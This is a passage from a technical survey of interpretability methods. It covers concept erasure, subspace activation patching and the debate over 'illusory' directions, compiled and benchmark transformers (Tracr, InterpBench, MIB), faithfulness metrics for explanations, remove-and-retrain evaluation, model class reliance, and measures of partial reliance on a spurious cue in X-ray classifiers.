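The model's output is now $T + C/2$, so erasing the stamp has made the output depend on it. The stamp is also still partly predictable from the new numbers, so a second round deletes the only remaining direction. Both numbers become 0, and the model can no longer detect a cloudy lung. A researcher who looked only at the damage would conclude that the model had relied heavily on the stamp.

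One control is to delete the same number of random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did. In this example, deleting any two different directions removes all the information, so the control would expose the problem. The control is less convincing in a large model, where random directions may hold less useful information than those a probe finds. Erasing an unrelated property that is just as easy to detect would be a fairer comparison.

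The choice of direction matters too. Adding a stamp changes only the first number here, so removing that change leaves $(T, T)$ and the correct output. The direction that best detects a cue can therefore be the wrong one to delete. Similarly, Emneby and colleagues' most accurate probe gave the wrong direction to swap.

Erasure can also miss reliance, because the model may keep a copy of the cue in another layer or at another word, or encode it in a way that linear probes cannot detect but later layers can use.

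### Can a patch create its own pathway?

A component usually holds many kinds of information, so researchers often try to patch only the part that represents the cue. They choose a *subspace*, which in the simplest case is a single direction $v$ of length 1, and copy the activity along it from run A to run B:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search finds such a direction by training $v$ so that the patch produces the intended answers as often as possible. Makelov and colleagues argue that this can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

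Their smallest example is a network with three internal units that returns its input unchanged:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third appears to carry the signal. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the third unit hasn't changed. This happens because the patch uses the variation in the first unit to make the second unit nonzero. Copying both of the first two units would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

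Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They trained one direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream, both meant to represent the order of the names. They measured how much a patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100% means the gap is gone on average, and above that the model tends to score the wrong name higher.

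| What they copied | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The MLP direction, readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual-stream direction, readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "readable part" of a direction is what remains after removing the part that doesn't affect the output of the next weights. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP layer have no effect on its output, so a trained direction can make heavy use of them. Keeping only the readable part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but preserved most of the residual-stream direction's effect.

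Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activity naturally varies in ways that later weights do not pass on, and that a good representation may include some of that variation. They apply the same test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone accepts as the real pathway. Patching it gives 5, but patching with only its readable part gives 1.8, so the unit would fail the test.

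That calculation leaves the readable part at less than length 1. The patching formula requires rescaling it to length 1, which makes the output 5, so the third unit passes. But the supposedly illusory direction has the same readable part after rescaling, so it passes too. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6 and does better than the third unit. The test therefore can't identify the real pathway in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues describe the distinction as artificial in the small example, because a different choice of axes swaps the roles of the directions, so their case has to rest on GPT-2.

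Wu and colleagues object to that evidence because a patch that switches 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets over 90% right, looks to them like a failure to find anything. They add that the preference score can fall by half when the probability of the right name moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component is important if patching it consistently removes half of the preference, even if that patch alone can't change the answer.

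The result for the whole MLP layer is more decisive than either score. Copying all of the layer's activations from the other sentence had almost no effect in the intended direction, so the layer normally contributes little to this choice of name. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer may instead contain two signals that cancel out, but its net contribution would still be small. The patch shows that the model *can* respond to this direction. To establish that the model normally relies on the direction, researchers also need to show that the complete component matters and that the effect remains without the ignored part.

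Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. They argue that this training may only find a direction that makes the model return the other fact's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones, which would make a discovered direction much more convincing.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any model

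To show that a network implements a particular algorithm, researchers often match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activity, swap the values in both, and measure how often the outputs agree. This rate is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The map used to match activity to variables is usually linear, as in distributed alignment search.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction almost any algorithm fits almost any network. The proof assumes that:

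- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
- every layer retains enough information to identify the input;
- at every layer, some activity can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network gives the same answers as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

A sufficiently flexible map can then work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activity, find the algorithm's output after a swap, and choose activity that makes the network produce that output, so that the map determines the answer and the network only has to output it.

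The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They used sentences like the ones about Mary and John, and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, and also worked on small trained models that could not do the task. In a larger model that learned the task, a linear map's accuracy followed the model's more closely as training progressed, but sometimes exceeded it. Linear maps may therefore also perform part of the task themselves.

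The flexible map failed when the test sentences contained new names. The maps had generalised to new sentences built from familiar names, even in random, untrained networks. This supports Wu and colleagues' advice to test on new examples, but the examples have to be different enough. Untrained networks are a useful negative control, because a map that fits one as well as it fits the trained model is not evidence of what the model learned in training.

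If models store some variables non-linearly, linear maps may miss them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports non-linear representations in small specialised networks, but no known case of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition on locating causal variables, methods that used non-linear functions in training scored substantially better. These methods may have found structure that linear methods miss, or their extra flexibility alone may have produced the gain. A comparison with untrained networks would help to separate these explanations.

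### Networks built to a known design

Researchers who build the mechanism themselves don't have to infer it from interventions. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. It lists the program's steps, works out which values each variable can take, and converts each step into an attention or MLP block. It then arranges the blocks in layers and fills in the weights.

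One of their programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", an MLP layer first marks each letter as 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention layer then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Each variable has its own directions in the residual stream. If an explainer reports that the attention layer detects "x", it is wrong, because the MLP layer does that.

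Unlike trained networks, these networks have mostly zero weights and activity values, and they don't pack several features into shared directions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train networks to follow known designs instead of writing the weights directly. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one based on a simplified account of how GPT-2 handles the sentences about Mary and John.

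Training a network only for correct answers would not guarantee that it uses the intended mechanism, so the training adds two requirements. Swapping the activity of a component that represents a variable must change the output as it would in the design, and swapping the activity of a component outside the design must leave the output unchanged. An earlier training method had only the first requirement, and its networks did part of the calculation in components that were supposed to be idle.

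Gupta and colleagues trained their main 16 networks until both requirements held in every validation case. They then replaced components with their average activity, and again only those in the design had an effect. But when they set components to zero, some outside the design also had an effect. They admit that the designs may be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

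A possible explanation, given the training method, is that a component outside the design adds the same amount to the output on every input, which breaks neither requirement. Averaging and swapping preserve this constant, while zeroing removes it. The network would then respond to differences between inputs as designed, but still need the constant to work. An explainer that reported the constant would be right about what the network needs to work but wrong about how it responds to those differences.

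The collection can distinguish between methods that earlier tests could not. ACDC, which finds important connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. Attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effects of interventions from gradients, did poorly in its basic form. A version based on integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. But Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because of the training. This weakens their argument that a method which fails on such simple networks can't succeed on large ones.

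### What MIB takes as the truth

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on four larger pretrained models as well. Nobody knows the true mechanisms of these models, so the benchmark mostly uses interventions as its standard. One part tests methods that find a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that is meant to perform a task. If $m$ measures the difference in score between two competing answers, the faithfulness of a circuit is

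$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here "nothing" means the model with every component patched. A circuit that behaves like the full model has $f = 1$. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits of many sizes and use the average distance from 1 as an error score. They also include one network with a known circuit, trained in the same way as those in InterpBench, and measure how well each method ranks the true connections above the others. Guessing would score 0.5 on that test.

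| Method | Known circuit (high is good) | GPT-2 error (low is good) | Qwen-2.5 error (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching with average activity | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with copied activity | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

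Exact patching has the lowest error on GPT-2 but does worse than randomly chosen connections on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They add that patching one connection at a time can't predict the effect of changing several together, which is the problem that backups and groups of heads create.

The ranking of the two versions of basic attribution patching also reverses. Using copied activity gives the lower error on GPT-2, where the benchmark also evaluates circuits with copied activity, but using average activity does slightly better on the known circuit. Scoring a method with the same kind of intervention it uses can favour it. However, with only one known circuit, a difference of 0.05 is weak evidence.

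Another part of MIB starts from a proposed algorithm. For addition, it assumes that the model uses a variable for carrying the one. A test could run the model on 17 + 25, where the units add up to more than 9, and copy in the carry from 30 + 47, where they don't. If the model adds as proposed, it should answer 32 instead of 42. In the best layer, distributed alignment search produced the expected answers in 35% of cases for Gemma-2 and 65% for Llama-3.1. On easy science questions, it reached 88% for Gemma-2 and 84% for Llama-3.1 with a variable that records the position of the right option.

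For this task, the benchmark scores methods against a guess about how the model adds. A high score supports that guess, but a low score can mean either that the method failed to find the variable or that the model adds in some other way. The benchmark can still rank methods, since whichever one controls the answer best has found the most useful representation.

### Changing what a model knows

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) test measures of faithfulness for written explanations by editing a model's knowledge to make two versions that should give the same answer for different reasons. When asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one version should say no because Berlin is, and the other should say no because London is. The explanation about Berlin matches the first version but not the second.

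A good faithfulness metric $F$ should therefore give a higher score to the matching explanation. If $Z$ is the set of pairs, with $u$ the matching explanation and $v$ the other, the metric's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs it ranks correctly:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v) \in Z} \mathbb{1}[F(u) > F(v)]$$

They built four tasks. The fact-checking task uses questions like the one about Paris. In the analogy task, a model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with a country. It can use either the relation between a capital and its country or the weaker one between a city and its country. The counting task asks how many items in a list belong to a category, after an edit that moves one item into the category and another out. The multi-step task changes one fact in a chain of reasoning without changing the answer.

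In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava make each edit by placing a new fact in the prompt with an instruction to use it, and they write the explanations to match the edits. They tested seven metrics on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of these change the written reasoning and measure how much the answer's probability changes. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, filler tokens replace it with dots, adding mistakes corrupts it, and paraphrasing rewords it. For the first three, an explanation is scored as more faithful when the probability changes more, and for paraphrasing, when it changes less. CC-SHAP compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the explanation. The table gives Qwen's result first and Gemma's second.

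| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

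No metric was significantly better than 0.5 for both models on all four tasks. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases but significantly so in only five. No metric reached significance on the multi-step task, which had 200 examples.

The other two metrics, simulatability and counterfactual edits, scored between 0 and 0.08. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. The counterfactual metric inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Both scores are low because the metrics usually rate the two explanations equally, which the formula counts as a failure, and not because they usually rate the wrong explanation higher. Even a metric that labeled each explanation "faithful" or "unfaithful" by coin flip would score only 0.25.

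The test also depends on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring how likely each explanation was under the edited model, assuming the matching one would be more likely. This held for nearly all fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs. They suspect that the edits to capitals conflicted with well-known facts.

The analogy results are therefore a weak test of the metrics. If the intended labels were right in only half of the pairs, and the errors were unrelated to a metric's choices, even a perfect metric would score 0.5. A model may also choose France over Tonga because it associates Paris with France, without using either relation. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.94 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen might reflect a preference for one wording, since one explanation always mentions capitals and the other only cities. Swapping the two edited models would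 normally expose such a preference, but here the explanation about cities fits both models.

Passing the check doesn't fully establish what the model relied on either. When a new fact is in the prompt, a text that repeats it will be less surprising whether or not the model used the fact to answer. The evidence is stronger for the fact-checking task, where the edit should turn a "yes" into a "no", and a changed answer shows that the new fact mattered. The counting task provides no such evidence because the right answer is the same before and after the edit.

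The failures on fact-checking are therefore the most damaging. The filler-tokens metric ranked 82% of the pairs correctly for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma, so a developer who validated it on one model could be badly misled about the other. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting a text short can produce nonsense, and that the model's answer may then change because the input is strange.

They repeated three tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, a method that edits the model's weights instead of its prompt. On fact-checking, the score for filler tokens fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and the score for early answering fell from 0.75 to 0.48. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods on this task and conclude that the choice makes little difference. But that correlation comes from simulatability and counterfactual edits, which score almost zero with either method. Across the other six results,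 the correlation is about −0.4, so which metrics look best depends on the editing method.

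## Retraining without the cue

The tests described so far keep the trained model and change its input or its internal activity. Either change can produce inputs or activity unlike any that occurred in training. Retraining avoids this problem. Researchers delete the cue from the data, train a new model on what is left, and check whether accuracy drops.

"Retraining without the cue" can refer to two procedures, which people often confuse. In one, a researcher chooses a cue and tests it by deleting it from every example. The other tests an explainer, which selects what to delete from each example separately.

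### Removing a named cue

Statisticians call the first procedure *leave-one-covariate-out*, a covariate being an input variable. Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, describe it in steps like these:

1. Split the data into two halves.
2. Train a model $\hat\mu$ on the first half, using every variable.
3. Delete variable $j$ and train again on the same half by the same method, which gives $\hat\mu_{-j}$.
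4. For each example in the second half, compute how much larger the new model's error is, and test whether the typical increase is above zero.

For an example with input $x$ and outcome $y$, the increase is

$$\Delta_j = |y - \hat\mu_{-j}(x)| - |y - \hat\mu(x)|$$

Lei and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 200 examples and 500 variables, only five of which affected the outcome. They used the lasso, a method that gives most variables a weight of exactly zero. The first model kept the five real variables and 12 irrelevant ones. When they retrained without each of these 17 in turn, the error rose clearly for the five real variables and hardly changed for the others.

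This is the right result for someone looking for useful variables. But the first model also used the 12 useless ones. It gave all 17 a nonzero weight, so changing any of the 12 would have changed its output.

### Removing what the explainer ranks highest

The second procedure is *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it for image classifiers:

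1. Train a classifier and use the explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
5. Compare the accuracy with what remains after removing the same share of pixels at random.

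Hooker and colleagues remove the pixels an explainer ranks as most important, retrain the classifier, and score the explainer higher the more accuracy falls. They retrain because deletion alone produces inputs unlike the training data. Their classifier got 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, it got 0.5% right, but a new classifier trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original classifier had failed largely because the images were unlike those it was trained on.

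They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. The table gives some of their ImageNet results.

| Ranking | Accuracy without the top 90% (low is good) | Accuracy with only the top 10% (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
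| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

The last two methods compute gradients on noisy copies of the image, then average the squared gradients or take their variance. In the first column they are far ahead, while the three standard explainers do worse than random. In the second column the standard explainers beat random and VarGrad comes last. Hooker and colleagues gave the reverse test little weight because most of its results fell within a narrow range. Still, an explainer's rank depends heavily on which test a researcher chooses.

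### The new model can find a substitute

The main objection to both procedures is short:

1. Retraining produces a different model.
2. The new model may learn to use a substitute for the cue.
3. So unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the original model ignored the cue.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a model that uses only feature $x_1$, even though $x_2$ predicts the label equally well. Suppose both features match the label perfectly and the two classes are equally common. The table shows what happens when researchers delete the features that an explainer names.

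| Explainer names | Original model's accuracy | New model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (correct) | 50% | 100% |
| $x_2$ (wrong) | 100% | 100% |
| Both (half wrong) | 50% | 50% |

Retraining gives the correct explanation and the wrong one the same score, and it gives a better score to the explanation that also credits a feature the model ignores. The same problem would arise with a classifier that used only the stamp on the X-rays, because a model retrained without the stamp could learn to use the lungs.

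Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the explainer described, and that redundant features can hide an effect. They recommend removing features in stages and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy when the last of a redundant group is removed. Such a fall shows that the features were redundant, but not which of them the original model used. For models that use only some of their inputs, Hooker and colleagues recommend masking the ignored inputs before retraining, which requires already knowing much of what the test is meant to find out. They consider masking unnecessary for deep networks because every input can contribute. But a trained network can ignore a useful feature, as Zhang and colleagues found with the shapes in the centre of their images.

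One of their own demonstrations shows how the two questions come apart. They simulated data with 16 features:

$$x_i = \frac{a_i z}{10} + d_i\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends on whether $z$ is positive. All the features share the noise $\eta$, and $\epsilon$ is a little extra noise. Twelve of the features have $a_i = 0$, so they contain no information about the label. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then deleted features, starting with those 12. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until the deletions reached the informative features.

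"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" interprets the early fall in accuracy as a false alarm. But the best linear model gives weight to the 12 features because they help it cancel the shared noise, like the suppressor variables described earlier. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model was using them. ROAR correctly showed that they aren't needed to predict the label, since a retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone, each of which contains it in a different proportion.

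A fall in accuracy after retraining can mislead too. Suppose an X-ray classifier uses only the lungs and scores 80%. New classifiers score 95% when trained with the stamps and 80% when trained without them. The stamps contain information that the rest of the image lacks, but the original classifier never used it.

Comparing the new models with the original gives better evidence. If the original scored 95% and no classifier could exceed 80% without the stamp, the original would have to be using the stamp, by the same proof that applies to planted cues. But retraining shows only what a few training runs achieved, which may be below the ceiling $p^*$. A small gap may just mean that the new models trained badly.

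ROAR can also reward an explainer for deleting more than the original model relied on. Hooker and colleagues observed that the two methods with the best scores seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. Deleting an entire dog leaves little evidence for any new classifier to use, even if the original used only the ears.

### What retraining does measure

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the result of such a comparison *algorithm reliance*, because the two models share a training algorithm. They point out that the comparison measures how much the cue helps a particular learning method on a particular dataset, not how much either model relies on it. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as closer to a test of whether an explainer finds the key features of a dataset.

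It is often useful to know how much a cue helps a learning method. For example, a hospital deciding whether to erase the stamps before it trains its next classifier needs to know how much accuracy it would lose. But to find out whether its current classifier depends on the stamps, it has to test that classifier.

### The range across all good models

Fisher and colleagues also give a precise way to describe the gap between one model and all the good ones. They measure a single model's reliance by the factor by which its error grows when the cue's values are shuffled between examples, so that 1 means no reliance. They then consider every model $f$ in a chosen class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected error $L$ is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model:

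$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}$$

*Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance that any model in this set has on the cue.

If the lowest value in the range is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the cue, including models nobody has examined. Researchers can force this by relabelling a dataset around a planted cue. If the highest value is close to 1, no good model relies on the cue much. When the range is wide, researchers can't infer a model's reliance from its accuracy and must test the model itself.

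Two identical features produce a wide range. Let $x_1 = x_2$, with variance 1, and let the outcome be $x_1$ plus noise with variance 0.5. Consider the models

$$f = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

The models all make the same predictions, with a squared error of 0.5. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the error to $0.5 + 2w^2$, so the reliance on $x_1$ is $1 + 4w^2$. The reliance is 1 if the model uses only $x_2$, 2 if it uses both equally, and 5 if it uses only $x_1$. Leaving out $x_1$ and retraining does not raise the error in any of these cases.

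Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They could not inspect it, so they trained models to predict the scores it had given 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Each number in the table is a ratio of errors, and a model counts as "good" if its error is no more than about 10% above the reference model's.

| Variables | Retraining without them | Reference model's reliance | Range across good models |
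|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.00–1.56 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 1.87 | 2.78 | 1.77–3.61 |

Retraining without race and sex slightly reduced the error, but this does not rule out reliance on them. A model with nearly the same accuracy could rely on them enough for shuffling them to raise its error by 56%. By contrast, every good model in the class relied substantially on the second group of variables. Extending these results to COMPAS requires assuming that some good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies for them.

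Fisher and colleagues could compute the range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but left neural networks as an open problem. Researchers can train several networks and test each one, but those networks may all fall in one part of the range.

### Evidence left behind by negative scores

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the poor results of standard explainers in ROAR. Many explainers give positive scores to features that support the predicted class and negative scores to features that count against it. ROAR deletes features from the highest score down, so it deletes strongly negative ones last even though they also affect the model's prediction.

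Suppose a dataset has ten classes with 100 pictures each, and stripes appear on all 100 zebras and on 50 of the cats. An explainer correctly scores stripes as evidence for "zebra" and against "cat". ROAR then deletes the stripes from the zebras and leaves them on the cats. Before the deletion, a third of the striped pictures were cats. Afterwards all of them are, so stripes are a more reliable sign of a cat for the retrained classifier than they were for the original.

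A feature can get a negative score for a class it supports. If a patch of fur adds 1 to the model's score for "cat" and 2 to its score for "dog", the probability of "cat" falls, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Negative scores on a cat's body are therefore not necessarily mistakes by the explainer.

Cai and colleagues' remedy is the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked features and deletes the rest. They argue that Hooker and colleagues underrated it because they compared explainers that keep the sign of their scores with others that discard it. To save time, they also fine-tune the original network instead of training from scratch. The fastest version updates only the last layer, using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, so it takes about a hundredth of the computation. A companion test deletes the features with the largest scores, regardless of sign, then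 tunes the last layer.

An extended version of the paper (2025) gives the accuracies behind the comparison, measured on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 90% of each image removed.

| Explainer | ROAR (low is good) | Keep and retrain (high is good) | Keep and tune last layer (high is good) | Delete by size and tune last layer (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3% | 63.3% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
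| Gradient | 74.1% | 72.6% | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 84.2% | 83.5% | 23.9% | 20.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 79.5% | 83.9% | 31.6% | 19.7% |

For the plain gradient, the lowest-ranked tenth of the image (first column) was at least as useful as the highest-ranked tenth (second column). This supports the diagnosis that negative scores mark important features.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. Cai and colleagues count it as a success that the new tests rank integrated gradients first on all three small datasets, as they expected from its theory. But its lead in the second column is only 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1 between runs, and no explainer beats random in the last column. Judging a validator by an explainer's expected rank is also backwards, because the validator is meant to judge the explainer. The expectation also failed in a larger test on ImageNet, where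 Cai and colleagues measured the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and deleting features (larger is better). Integrated gradients scored 21.5 on a convolutional network and 3.3 on a transformer, while a version that averages over noisy copies scored 30 on both.

Keeping features instead of deleting them doesn't solve the substitute problem. In the example with two equally good features, a retrained model could reach 100% with either $x_1$ or $x_2$. Freezing all but the last layer helps if the earlier layers discard $x_2$, but if they encode it, the retrained last layer can use it even if the original one did not. Like a probe, this method can therefore flag a cue that the model encodes but does not rely on.

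### When the deleted area reveals the answer

Deleting pixels leaves an outline that can reveal the class. If an explainer marks the whole bird in every photograph, ROAR replaces each bird with a bird-shaped patch of flat colour, and a new classifier can learn to recognise the shapes. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on the outlines alone and found that the outlines contained almost as much information about the class as the altered images did.

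In ROAR, this leakage makes a good explainer look worse, because the new classifier stays accurate. In the reverse test, it can make a useless explainer look good. For example, an explainer could mark the top edge of every image the model calls "ill" and the bottom edge of every other image. The position of the remaining strip would reveal the model's answer, so the explainer could score very well whatever the model relied on. The remedy from Cai and colleagues is also vulnerable to this problem.

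Rong and colleagues reduce the leakage by filling the deleted area with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, which makes its outline harder to detect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adopts their method for this reason. Cai and colleagues object that many explainers define their scores relative to a particular baseline, so a test that fills in different values may be biased against those explainers.

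*Hide&Seek* (2026), a paper on networks that learn to explain their own predictions, derives a condition under which leakage would be impossible. Let $X_S$ be the features that remain, and draw the deleted ones from their distribution given $X_S$. The altered inputs then have the same distribution as real ones:

$$p(X_S)\,p(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S) = p(X)$$

This holds for a fixed set $S$, but an explainer chooses a different set for each image, and the choice itself can carry information. Realistic filling can also restore the cue. If every cloudy lung in the data comes with a stamp, deleting the stamp and filling the gap from this distribution puts the stamp back.

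### Random seeds and the cost of training

Two training runs on the same data give different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. A fall in accuracy means little unless it is large compared with the variation between runs. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on STL10, another set of photographs, integrated gradients averaged 42.6% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 5.1. SmoothGrad averaged 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Given that variation, the gap of 5.6 points is fairly weak evidence.

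Training runs that reach the same accuracy can produce models that rely on different features. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ predict equally well, one run may produce a model that uses $x_1$ and the next a model that uses $x_2$. Averaging over more runs makes the estimate of the cue's value more precise, but it doesn't reveal which feature the original model used.

Repeated training soon takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in total. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight explainers at five levels of deletion with three repeats, which takes 120 training runs. It reports ROAR only on CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long.

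Repeating a large language model's original training even once is usually infeasible, and a cue such as deference to professors appears in the training text in too many forms to delete. If the suspected cue entered during fine-tuning, developers can start from the model before that stage and repeat only the fine-tuning, with the cue removed from the data. This measures what the cue in the fine-tuning data added, although the model may have learned the same habit earlier.

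Another option is to continue training the finished model on data in which the cue no longer predicts anything. Cai and colleagues tested their fine-tuning shortcuts only on image classifiers. Continued training starts from weights that may already contain the cue, so if the model still responds to it afterwards, the extra training may have been too short.

*Unlearning* methods instead train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. This can damage related knowledge or leave a copy of the cue behind, as can erasing a concept from a model's activity. Researchers can check an unlearning method on a small model by comparing the result with a model trained from scratch without the cue. Even if the two matched perfectly, unlearning would have the same problem of substitutes as retraining, though it would take less compute.

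## Measuring partial reliance

A classifier can rely partly on the hospital stamp. Researchers usually report how much it does as an average over many images, but models that use the stamp in very different ways can have the same average.

### Three models with the same average

Suppose a classifier gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1. As before, $C = 1$ if the image has a stamp and $T = 1$ if the lung is cloudy. Consider three possible classifiers:

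- The *switching model* uses only the stamp on images from portable scanners, which make up half of the total, and only the lungs on the rest.
- The *adding model* takes half of its score from each feature, so its score is $C/2 + T/2$.
- The *joint model* counts the stamp only if the lung is cloudy. Its score is $T/2 + CT/2$.

A researcher tests the models on four X-rays, two from portable scanners. All four show a stamp and a cloudy lung, and every model gives every image a score of 1.

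| Measurement | Switching | Adding | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score without the stamp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall on each image | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 on all four | 0.5 on all four |
| Average fall if the lungs are edited to look clear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Changed answers if "pneumonia" needs a score of 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed answers if "pneumonia" needs a score of 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

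The three models have the same average on the original images. Looking at the images one by one identifies the switching model, and repeating the test on clear lungs identifies the joint model. Counting changed answers is much less informative, because a small shift in the threshold raises the count from zero to four for the adding and joint models.

Under the switching model, anyone X-rayed with a portable scanner gets a diagnosis that isn't based on their lungs, and a researcher who saw only the average of 0.5 would miss this. Whether a model counts as switching or joint depends on what the researcher varies, because in the switching model the stamp interacts with the type of scanner.

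Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, separate the effect of each of two features from the effect they have only in combination. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present, then

$$\Phi_C = v(\{C\}) - v(\varnothing), \qquad \Phi_T = v(\{T\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

$$\Phi_{CT} = v(\{C,T\}) - v(\{C\}) - v(\{T\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

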